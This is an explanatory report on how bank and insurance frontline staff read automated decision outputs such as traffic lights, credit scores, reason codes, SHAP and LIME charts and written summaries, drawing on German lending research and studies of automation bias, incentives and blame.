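# How frontline staff interpret automated decisions and explain them to customers

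## How an automated decision reaches the customer through staff

Banks, insurers and public bodies use automated decision systems to approve, refuse or price many of the applications they receive. These systems produce a decision or recommendation about a person from data, using either fixed rules or a model that a computer has derived from past cases. The customer often hears the result from an employee who did not make the decision, such as a loan adviser, insurance agent, claims handler or call-centre worker. These frontline staff have to interpret the system's output, which may be a colour, a score, or an approval or refusal, sometimes with a list of reasons. They also have to judge whether the output can be right for the customer, and explain what happened and why.

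Several people and firms contribute to an automated decision, and the employee who talks to the customer may see little of their work. For a loan, a credit bureau calculates a score, managers set the bank's limits, programmers build those limits into software, and an adviser tells the customer the result. Researchers have traced this process in some detail for consumer loans in Germany.

### The German lending study

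In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied what influences the people who work alongside automated credit systems. Most of the team belongs to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. They looked at German consumer loans of up to about one million euros; above that amount, banks commonly involve more people. After desk research, they held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and other non-profit groups. They then held 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders in management, customer advice, audit, IT and other posts. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, and people from a financial research institute, the credit bureau Schufa and BaFin, the German financial supervisor. After each round, the team redrew a map of the lending process that showed who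 passes what to whom. The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to HIIG's project page, *human in the loop*.

The study therefore records what experts say about the process. The team did not report watching advisers at work, and its list of interviewees includes no loan applicants. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a practice report on the same project, that they saw a small part of a complex reality and that some banks may work differently. The practice report is the more exact of the two publications on who can see and change what, which matters most here.

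### One application, step by step

A nurse who asks her bank for €15,000 to replace her car can apply online, at a branch or through an independent adviser. Her own entries are the only part of the process she controls, and they are easy to get wrong. Experts who spoke to Züger and colleagues often named input errors as an obstacle to a successful application. An adviser at a branch can catch errors that she might miss when filling in the form alone. One banking expert also complained that online forms have no field for free text. The system therefore never receives important details of the nurse's finances that the form doesn't ask for.

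The bank's software rates the nurse on what the bank already knows about her income, spending and account history. It also obtains a score from a credit bureau, in Germany usually Schufa, that sums up in one number how likely she is to repay. According to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), Schufa's score depends, among other things, on whether the person repaid earlier loans and how many accounts, loans and credit cards they have. The bureau calculates the score in its own system, so the adviser cannot adjust it. The nurse can request a free copy of her data once a year and check it for mistakes.

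Many scores come from a learned model. With such a model, nobody decides in advance how much a missed payment should count. A computer works through past loans, compares the people who repaid with those who did not, and calculates the weights that best separate them. The typical technique in lending, according to BaFin, is logistic regression, a statistical method that is decades old. It multiplies each fact about the applicant (x) by its weight (w), adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

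z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented example, the nurse's facts add up to z = −3, which gives a 4.7% probability of default. A missed phone bill adds 1.2, raising z to −1.8 and the probability to 14.2%. Anyone with access to the weights can see exactly how much the phone bill changed the result, which is why BaFin calls logistic regression transparent in principle. The trade-off is that it cannot normally capture more complicated patterns.

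Before a bank can act on a probability of 14.2%, it must decide how much risk it will accept. This limit is called the cut-off. A bank might show green below 6%, red above 20% and yellow in between. With those cut-offs, the phone bill has moved the nurse from green to yellow. Banks also apply fixed rules written by people, such as refusing an applicant whose income is below a certain sum or asking for a review if she is still on probation in her job. In the banks that Züger and colleagues describe, management sets these rules based on interest rates, the law and how much risk the bank is willing to take, and IT staff build them into the system, with no involvement from the branch in either step.

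The adviser sees the result as a traffic light. Green means that the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means refusal. Züger and colleagues report that the system does not display the score and other data behind the colour by default, and that advisers rarely look them up. When the result is clearly green or red, the adviser has in practice no room to decide. A red result is reviewed at a higher level only if the adviser recognises an exceptional case or the customer expressly asks for a review, so a customer who does not know that she can ask depends on the adviser to recognise that her case is exceptional.

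Yellow means that the system has reached no clear recommendation. The case then goes by referral to an underwriter, a specialist who assesses risk and may decide cases the system cannot settle. German banks call this person a risk analyst. The adviser may attach an opinion, but it does not bind the analyst. The analyst sees the automated rating and everything else the bank holds on the applicant, and has the authority to override the rating, which means approving a loan despite a poor rating or refusing one despite a good rating. The experts estimated that an analyst makes one or two decisions a day, which leaves time to check whether the information is plausible. Some added that regulation narrows the analyst's freedom, and one saw a growing preference among supervisors for automated processes over human discretion.

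The paper says front-desk advisers, as well as analysts, have a mandate to overrule the system, while the practice report says advisers have no leeway in clear cases. Both can be true if the advisers' power is to move a case out of the automated process. Advisers described starting a manual assessment for people whose circumstances did not fit the form. One recalled a mortgage for parents on parental leave, which became possible when a caseworker found the case understandable and said to process it manually. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the project, likewise says front-desk staff make decisions only in exceptional cases that need an individual solution. The advisers quoted in the two publications did not describe changing a red light to green themselves.

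An expert in credit risk told the researchers that people make the decisions, whatever the rating. That describes the analyst's work fairly well but not the adviser's. Züger and colleagues list personal contact with applicants as a factor only in the adviser's work, and the employee who sees the most of the file is not normally the one who deals with the customer.

### Three arrangements between staff and system

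The work on the nurse's application could have been divided in any of three ways, and each puts staff in quite a different position when she asks the reason for the decision.

Sometimes staff make the decision themselves, using the system's output as advice. The risk analyst, for example, treats the rating as one consideration among several. The analyst's own reasons are part of the real explanation because they helped produce the outcome.

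In other cases staff pass on a decision they cannot change, as an adviser does with a clear green or red. BaFin found that some German banks had gone further and fully automated some instalment loans, so that employees mostly played no part. For new clients, an employee recorded the credit rating, confirmed the terms and entered them in the contract. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 banks that used artificial intelligence (AI) for credit scoring, fraud detection or both. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) notes that the banks understood human involvement in different ways, and that in some cases it meant only explaining the credit decision to customers who asked. An employee in this position has no reasons of their own to give, so anything they add to what the system or the decision's owner supplies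 is a guess, however experienced they are.

In the remaining arrangement, the system decides the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to an analyst, as with the yellow light. Advisers therefore have to know whether the system or an analyst decided a particular case before they can explain the decision and say honestly who made it.

A job title is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do about a decision. The same adviser may tell one customer about a refusal that cannot be changed and refer another customer's yellow case. The phrase "human in the loop" is also less informative than it sounds, because banks and regulators use it for any human part in an automated process, from an analyst who spends half a day on a file to an employee who reads out the result.

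Insurance has the same parts under different names. An agent enters the applicant's details, and a rules engine (software that compares the entries with the insurer's written conditions) may accept the application, decline it, set a price or refer it to an underwriter. After a loss, a claims handler enters the claim. Software may approve payment if the claim is small and simple, and send other claims to a person with authority to settle them. The agent, like the loan adviser, can correct an entry or add information but cannot usually change the insurer's conditions. The most visible difference from lending is that an insurer's system often produces a price, whereas a lender's traffic light ends in a yes or a no. The agent therefore has to explain why a policy costs what it does as well as why the insurer refused an application.

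### How far learned models have spread

The experts in the German study said that banks' credit-checking systems followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, meaning methods that derive a model from data. That claim rests mainly on what managers said. Some staff who used the system every day called it AI.

A year earlier, BaFin had described the usual techniques in automated lending as machine learning, with logistic regression as its example. This contradiction is partly about terminology. Logistic regression is old and simple enough that many bankers would not think of it as AI, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) note in *AI's impact on banking*, the ECB's newsletter article on its workshops, that it is still unsettled whether it counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. They also report that none of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning once it is in use. A learned model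 in daily use is therefore a fixed formula, and to counter staff it looks much like a set of rules. A bank can also feed a credit bureau's learned score into its own fixed rules, in which case only the last step of the decision is rule-based.

Surveys of AI use give very different figures depending on what they count. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, found in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were using AI, but it counted uses such as writing up minutes and generating code. The report lists credit scoring as a use but doesn't give the share of banks using AI for it.

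By a rough estimate from ECB figures, about one in seven of the large banks that reported in 2024 used AI for credit scoring. Ten banks in the ECB's workshops did so, and the ECB says they made up about 67% of the large banks that reported having such a system in operation, which implies a total of roughly 15. Singh and colleagues put the number of large banks reporting in 2024 at 110. The workshop banks mostly used models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of learned yes-or-no questions. None used generative AI, the kind that writes text, to score credit. Many kept their older tools running alongside the new ones. People generally made the decision with the model's support, except on small retail loans, which the ECB's document describes as "sometimes" automated on one page and "often" on another. The banks supplied all this information themselves, and Singh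 and colleagues warn against generalizing from it to the whole sector.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 54% of respondents to its worldwide survey reporting that they used AI to model credit risk. This figure appears to include pilot projects. It covers financial services as a whole, so it gives no rate for insurers' underwriting or claims decisions. A firm may also model the risk in its loan book without using the model to decide any application.

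German lenders seem to be moving more slowly. In December 2025 HIIG wrote that if-then rules were still the prevailing method and that adaptive AI was not yet widely used in credit checks. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, the joint body of the German banking associations, named credit checks on individuals as one of two main uses for what the AI Act calls high-risk AI, but added "prospectively" in brackets. Advisers may not notice when the change comes, because a bank can replace the rules behind a traffic light with a learned model and keep the same three colours on the screen.

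## What the output says and how staff misread it

The nurse's adviser sees a yellow light, and the risk analyst sees a 14.2% probability of default. Both come from the same calculation, but they justify telling the nurse different things. Other systems show staff a list of reason codes, a chart of factor weights or a written summary, and people misread each format in a different way.

### Colours and scores

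An adviser who sees a red light can say that the application doesn't qualify for automatic approval, but not why or by how much. Red can mean that the estimated risk was high or that the applicant failed a fixed rule, such as a minimum income. If the applicant failed a fixed rule, the adviser can name the one fact responsible, but a high risk estimate is a total to which every factor contributed. The adviser needs to find out which of these happened before giving any reason.

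A score estimates how often people with similar records default. The nurse's 14.2% means that, of 100 borrowers with records like hers, about 14 would default and 86 would repay. The figure doesn't show which group she belongs to, so staff would be wrong to tell her that she is expected to default. They would usually be wrong to say so after a red light too, because the invented bank shows red above 20%, and at 20% four out of five borrowers still repay.

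The estimate can also overstate or understate an applicant's risk, even when the model ranks applicants well. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model assigned the defaulter the higher risk about 95% of the time. But its probabilities failed the researchers' own test of how well they matched actual default rates.

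In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated the credit records, so they knew each person's true risk and could measure the error more directly. For declined applicants, the typical error was 0.23 to 0.30 on the scale of z, the total in the nurse's calculation. With an error of up to 0.3 in either direction, the nurse's true risk could be anywhere from about 11% to 18%.

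The cut-off is company policy, so a bank that showed green up to 15% would approve the nurse on the same data. An adviser can accurately say that her estimated risk is above this bank's limit for automatic approval. The adviser would need a separate affordability check to tell her "You can't afford this loan." Pratama and Tseng set their cut-off at 36.2%, using a standard formula that balances missed defaults against false alarms. They call that formula "economically arbitrary" and report that the choice of cut-off affects a lender's costs more than the choice of model does.

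### Reason codes and the comparison behind them

A reason code is a short standard phrase naming a factor that counted against the applicant, such as "length of employment". How lenders choose these codes is easiest to see in a scorecard, a model that awards points for each factor and adds them up, with more points meaning lower risk.

Suppose a delivery driver applies to a US lender whose scorecard has four factors and a cut-off of 130. The driver scores 120, so the lender refuses the loan. To decide which factors were responsible, the lender has to compare the driver's points on each factor with a benchmark, such as the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored just above the cut-off.

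| Factor | Driver | All applicants | Driver's shortfall | Just above the cut-off | Driver's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | **18** |
| Card use | 25 | 50 | **25** | 30 | 5 |
| Time at address | 30 | 35 | 5 | 32 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 45 | 40 | none | 32 | none |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 40 | 132 | 12 |

Compared with all applicants, the driver is weakest on card use, but compared with people who barely passed, the driver is weakest on length of employment. People who barely pass tend to have weak card use too, so the driver's 25 points look fairly ordinary beside theirs.

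US rules allow both answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary to Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending. *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways to select reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore give the driver different main reasons and both comply.

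*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that a 2026 change to Regulation B did not affect this commentary. The paper favours comparison with applicants near the cut-off, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and to show the customer where the application fell short. That is a good argument if the driver wants to know what separated him from people who got the loan, but it does not make the other answer false.

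An employee can safely say that card use and length of employment both lowered the driver's score compared with other applicants. They are the top two factors in either comparison, although their order changes. The calculation does not support calling one of them "the reason."

The codes also don't show what would have changed the result. The driver needed ten more points from any source. Raising the points for card use to 30, the average among people who barely passed, would bring the total to only 125, still a refusal. Raising the points for length of employment to that group's average of 38 would bring the total to 138, enough to pass. If the scorecard awards more than 45 points for low debts, paying some off might also have been enough, but neither comparison would list existing debts as a reason.

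Reason codes can be vaguer than they look. The CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so an employee who tells the customer it was too short is interpreting the code. The codes also cover only what the system scored. The adviser may suspect that the driver's irregular hours were the problem, but if the scorecard has no such factor, they did not produce the score. If an analyst refuses a doubtful case after a referral, the scoring codes explain only part of the decision.

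### Charts of factor weights

A scorecard lists the points for each factor, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees has no such list, so developers run a separate calculation, called an attribution method, to estimate how much each factor contributed. The best known is SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the difference between an applicant's score and an average score among the factors. It adds the applicant's facts one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the results over the different orders in which the facts could be added.

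Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, give the example of Alice, who scores 720 when the average is 650. SHAP divides the 70 points as follows:

30 (income) + 25 (no late payments) + 20 (low debt relative to income) + 10 (long credit history) − 10 (new account) − 5 (high use of available credit) = 70

An employee looking at a chart of these weights can say that Alice's income raised her score by about 30 points compared with the average, given the rest of her record. The employee would be wrong to infer from the chart that a higher income would raise it further. Bauer and colleagues point out that a positive SHAP value measures how much Alice's current income contributed to her score, not the effect of changing that income. Changing one fact can also alter the weights of all the others.

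Even the direction of a weight can mislead staff. In Sudjianto and Burakov's study, one simulated applicant's oldest account was 24.5 years old, and the age of the credit file counted against this person. The researchers had built the simulation so that a young file lowered the risk of people who used much of their available credit. They warn that the result doesn't show that a long history is generally bad. An adviser who saw "credit history" on the negative side of the chart would probably tell the customer that the history was too short, when it had counted against them because it was long.

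A weight does not prove cause either. The nurse's missed phone bill raised her estimated risk because missed bills and defaults went together in past loans, but one need not cause the other. A bad month may cause both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a medical example in which a measurement depends on both diabetes and another factor. When the other factor is high, it accounts for some of the reading, which makes diabetes less likely. The calculation behind SHAP then gives that factor a weight against diabetes, although it does nothing to prevent the disease.

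The same puzzle arises in lending. Under the CFPB's commentary, lenders must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the applicant asks, the accurate answer is that the car's age and repayment were associated in past cases. An employee who adds a plausible story about people with old cars would be making it up.

A factor with a large weight may also add little new information about the customer. Among the declined applicants in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, revolving credit, such as credit cards, accounted for an average of 0.42 units of the gap between their scores and those of people who passed. Once the rest of the record was known, it added only 0.19 units of evidence about default, because late payments and recent credit applications already showed much of what card use could reveal about financial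 stress.

The chart's design can also mislead staff. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under EU data protection law, the SHAP display for a refused loan had two plots. One showed the score for "good credit" falling from an average of 0.7 to 0.32, and the other showed "bad credit" rising from 0.3 to 0.68. Red marked positive values in both, so a factor that hurt the applicant was blue in the "good credit" plot and red in the "bad credit" plot. Staff who use a traffic-light display all day could easily read the "good credit" plot backwards, because red there marked factors that helped the applicant.

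Charts can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which examined 3,735 cases of people working with AI output, reports this as a critical failure of explanations that use the same calculation as SHAP.

### When explanation methods disagree

The other widely used attribution method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most. LIME's weights measure how the output changes when a factor changes slightly, while SHAP's weights divide up the difference between the output and the average output. Alice's income could account for 30 points of that difference but already be so high that a small rise would change nothing. SHAP would then give income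 a large weight and LIME a small one, even though both calculations were correct.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 US data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The team then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

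Newer studies have found the same problem in credit data. In Pratama and Tseng's model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors, but two lists of ten drawn at random from the model's 17 inputs would share about six. The two methods' rankings of the factors agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.43, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Order matters to customers because a notice with four reasons leaves out every factor ranked fifth or lower.

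LIME also depends on random sampling, so running it again can change the result. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's weights for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

SHAP is steadier but still depends on choices that the employee never sees. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the invented example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a model rejects. Her age looks important when the calculation uses her exact age but less important when it uses an age band, although the model is the same. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of computing SHAP values in a credit case. LIME and one SHAP method agreed on whether age counted for or against the applicant, but the other SHAP method did not fully confirm the result. The methods agreed more about the length and size of the loan. The study recommends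 presenting factors on which the methods disagree as uncertain instead of combining them into one explanation.

The choice of comparison group changed the driver's main reason, and it can do the same with learned models. Sudjianto and Burakov explained each simulated refusal twice, first by comparing the applicant with 50 people chosen at random from those who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 from the same group whom the model treated most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. For one of them it moved from late payments to card and other revolving credit, because everyone in the more similar group had also paid late. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing its scores with the true risks, while keeping the same comparison group, changed the leading reason for only 7% of applicants. These figures come from simulated records with built-in interactions,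 so real lenders may see more or less change, but they show that "people who narrowly passed" is not specific enough to settle the main reason.

Some factors are safer than others to cite as reasons for refusing credit. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models trained on credit card data from Taiwan. The factors that predicted default best and worst kept similar ranks from model to model, while the ranks of others varied widely. The study cautions against citing a factor with an unstable rank, even when it appears near the top of the list.

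A correctly calculated list of reasons can still omit the factor most worth checking. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method assigns 2 of the 4 joint units to credit history and 2 to card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and credit applications. If the card figure were wrong, correcting it alone would remove all 4 units, but the notice would give the customer no reason to check it. An employee should therefore not tell a customer that an unlisted factor made no difference.

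### Written summaries

A written summary turns the weights into a few sentences or bullet points. It is the easiest output to repeat to a customer, but it can introduce errors that are not in the weights. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model an applicant's details and the four factors with the largest combined SHAP and LIME weights, each with a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. They instructed the model to write two or three plain sentences naming at least three factors. In one case they checked, the summary said that three factors raised the risk when, according to the weights, they lowered it. An adviser who read that summary aloud would have told the applicant that three factors that helped the application had counted against it.

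One checked case is not enough to estimate an error rate. The researchers also chose a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and a larger one may well make fewer such mistakes. But the summary read smoothly despite its errors, so an employee could have found them only by comparing it with the weights. The instructions to the model also included the five factors that mattered most across all applicants, so a summary could name a factor that is important in general but made little difference to this customer.

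Experience with other customers is not a reliable check either. In the same study, income raised the estimated risk of about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, partly because some people earn more than others. Staff therefore can't learn one explanation for "income" in a summary and repeat it to every customer.

### What staff believe the system is

Staff sometimes misread an output because they are wrong about what kind of system produced it. In the German lending study, Züger and colleagues found that employees often did not know whether their system followed fixed rules or used a trained model, or what difference it made. Some people, including experts directly involved in lending, significantly overestimated what the system could do. The researchers suggest this may affect how far staff trust its recommendations, but they did not measure how common the mistake was or whether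 it changed any decisions.

Wrongly calling a rating system "AI" may do little harm. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system had no place for it and recorded no income. The adviser called the system AI but understood exactly what the rating had left out. Overestimating the system is more dangerous, because an adviser who believed that it took account of a customer's whole situation might have told the man that the bank had already considered his severance payment.

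The type of system also affects how far an adviser can generalise from one case to another. If a fixed rule refuses everyone below a certain income, the adviser can give the same explanation to every customer it refuses. In a learned model, the same fact can count differently for two people because the rest of their records differ. An adviser who explains today's refusal by remembering last week's may then give a reason that applied to the earlier customer but not to this one.

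## Why staff accept results without checking them

An automated result can be wrong about a customer, and the employee who meets the customer may be the only person able to notice, yet that employee does not always check. Skipping the check is often reasonable, since banks buy rating systems partly so that advisers need not rework every application, and most results would prove correct. But staff also accept results that the customer's file contradicts. Their reasons vary, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. Training, for instance, will not help an adviser who knows a result is wrong but is afraid to say so.

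### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisations' responsibility for algorithmic advice, describes it as a mental shortcut: people follow the recommendation instead of looking for their own information. This shortcut also makes it easier for them to see the system as responsible for the result.

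*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that participants, who earned four cents for each correct decision, followed an AI's wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time on average when it gave no explanation. They followed correct recommendations more often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The 62.0% probably overstates automation bias, because some participants would have made the same mistake without advice.

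Explanations did not help participants, who followed wrong advice 62.5% of the time when the AI listed the factors behind its recommendation and 70.9% of the time when it predicted the outcome of the decision. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar result from research on screening innovations, where written explanations discouraged people from correctly rejecting flawed advice. If the same holds in lending, a fluent written summary could both contain an error and make staff less inclined to look for it.

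### Workload and the low yield of checking

People rely on a system more when they are short of time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure appeared to increase over-reliance. An adviser serving one customer while another waits usually has much less time for each case than a risk analyst.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as systems improve. Suppose an adviser needs ten minutes to compare an output with the file, and one output in 100 contains an error that the file would reveal. The adviser has to spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error found. If the bank improves the system until only one output in 500 is wrong, that rises to about 83 hours. An adviser who then stops checking may be using the time sensibly from their own point of view, but the customer with the wrong result bears the consequences. Hamsa Bastani and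 Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied this problem. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee a system as it becomes more reliable.

Some evidence on tiredness comes from real lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) uses the records of a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide each application after seeing an AI model's recommendation, to estimate how much the officers added to profits beyond the recommendations. They added more when they collected and used soft information, which is knowledge of the borrower that does not fit a standard data field, and less when they were mentally tired. Because the study measures profit, it doesn't show whether tired officers accepted more bad recommendations or rejected more good ones.

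### Bonuses and targets

Pay can give staff a reason not to challenge a result. Züger and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a lender's internal incentives influence how much risk an employee will take. Someone whose promotion depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than someone whose bonus depends on the total value of loans granted. The researchers did not measure how much any bonus scheme changed decisions.

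Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, measured an effect of pay in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers, and their choices affected real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports 2,512 participants, all recruited online. Each saw pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both.

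In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Many could also choose whether to see the AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both. Roughly 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

The repayment bonus made participants more likely to ask for the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper on the website Altiorem. When the wording drew attention to fairness, the gap in avoidance was about 10 points.

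Chan also tested whether participants just wanted less to read. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the plan registered before the study, describes a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the gap between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. Participants with a stake in repayment therefore seem to have been avoiding learning that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender. They had some reason to avoid it, because participants who did learn this were 7.4 points more likely to approve both loans, and approving the riskier one could lose them the bonus.

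The experiment shows that a one-dollar bonus can make people prefer not to know, but it didn't measure how often bank staff do the same. The participants had no supervisor, no customer to face and no career at stake, and real borrowers rarely come in pairs with risks as far apart as 10% and 90%. The direction of the effect is still a warning for any lender that makes explanations optional and pays staff by results.

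Paying staff by a wider set of results helps only partly. At the small-business lender, judging loan officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the damage from officers who put their own interests before the company's. But it also worsened the effects of fatigue and of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a system's advice even when it is good.

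### Fear of blame

If a risk analyst overrides an automated red light and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the analyst. If the analyst follows the red light and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out, because the bank never made the loan. The analyst's record therefore shows only the mistakes that came from overriding. Refusing everyone with a red light may still be the right policy for the bank, even if most of them would repay, since one default can cost more than several loans earn.

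Züger and colleagues describe the same pressure as part of error culture, meaning what an institution counts as a mistake and how it treats people who make one. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may study the case for longer, but they may also be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation, even when they find a problem with it. The researchers also ask whether colleagues discuss weaknesses in the process openly or whether criticism of the system is unwelcome, and whether the institution counts discrimination as an error. If it does not, staff who notice discrimination have no recognised error to report.

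Staff may have good grounds for the fear. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that people may hold an employee who works alongside an AI disproportionately responsible for harmful or contested outcomes, in lending and other fields. Employers can add to this by telling staff to "own the outcome" without settling who has the authority to override the AI. The paper recommends making that authority explicit and giving staff a safe way to report near misses.

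Being answerable for a decision can also make people more careful. Both *Computer Says No* and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, because people who expected to justify a decision examined it more thoroughly. The effect probably depends on which decisions they have to justify. An analyst who must give reasons for every decision has to check the ones that agree with the system too. If the bank asks for reasons only after an override, the easiest way to avoid giving them is to follow the system.

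Fear of judgement can even discourage staff from relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when they expected an HR manager to mark them down for using it. Some of them later ranked 20 other workers using profiles that showed each worker's accuracy and use of AI in an earlier job. They earned money for predicting who would do best in the next job, and they too penalised reliance on AI, although they had been judged the same way themselves. At a bank where relying on the computer looks lazy, staff may therefore override its decisions too often.

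### What staff do not know

An employee who overestimates the system, as some in the German study did, has little reason to check it. Züger and colleagues also noticed that most staff stressed the human expertise in their profession, but some thought the system's recommendations were superior because they were "more objective". The researchers expect that view to affect how often staff depart from the recommendations.

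Staff can also fail to see how an explanation would help them. In a second experiment, Chan showed participants a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

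This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could learn only from it whether the gap had caused the label. The certificate was a good reason to distrust the label if the gap had caused it, and largely irrelevant otherwise. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan's instructions took them through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

When a customer tells an adviser something that is not on the form, the adviser knows the customer's story but not what counted against the customer in the system's decision, and the story can feel like enough. An adviser who hears about the certificate might sympathise but still pass on the refusal without asking whether the employment gap contributed to it.

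Training may make staff less likely to accept results unchecked, though the evidence comes from far outside banking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. It finds the academy group less prone to automation bias and attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But the academy selects its students, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training from differences that existed before they arrived. The paper adds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so a course aimed at one may not affect the other.

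### How management presents the tool

Some employers now give AI systems names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. This was most common in large firms and in technology and financial services.

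The researchers then tested whether the label changes how carefully people check. They gave all the managers the same five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review them. One group read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the team had 813 participants.

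*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article on the research by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. In the paper itself, the decline is 16% and appears only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. Across all participants, the label made no significant difference to any of the main results.

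That 16% is a fall in a score called F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the real errors that a manager flags, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that are real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. The manager has found 40% of the errors (recall) and 67% of the flags are correct (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.50. In the affected group, the average F1 score was 0.44 when the drafts came from an AI tool and about 0.07 lower when they came from ALEX-3. Recall and precision both fell, so these managers missed more real errors and a larger share of their flags were wrong.

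When asked to divide accountability for the documents, they also assigned about 9 percentage points less to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. Half of the affected group asked for an additional review when the drafts came from a tool. The AI employee label raised that share by about 22 points, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Kropp, quoted in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), called this "passing the buck". A bank adviser would be doing the same by referring a doubtful case to an underwriter without first reading the file.

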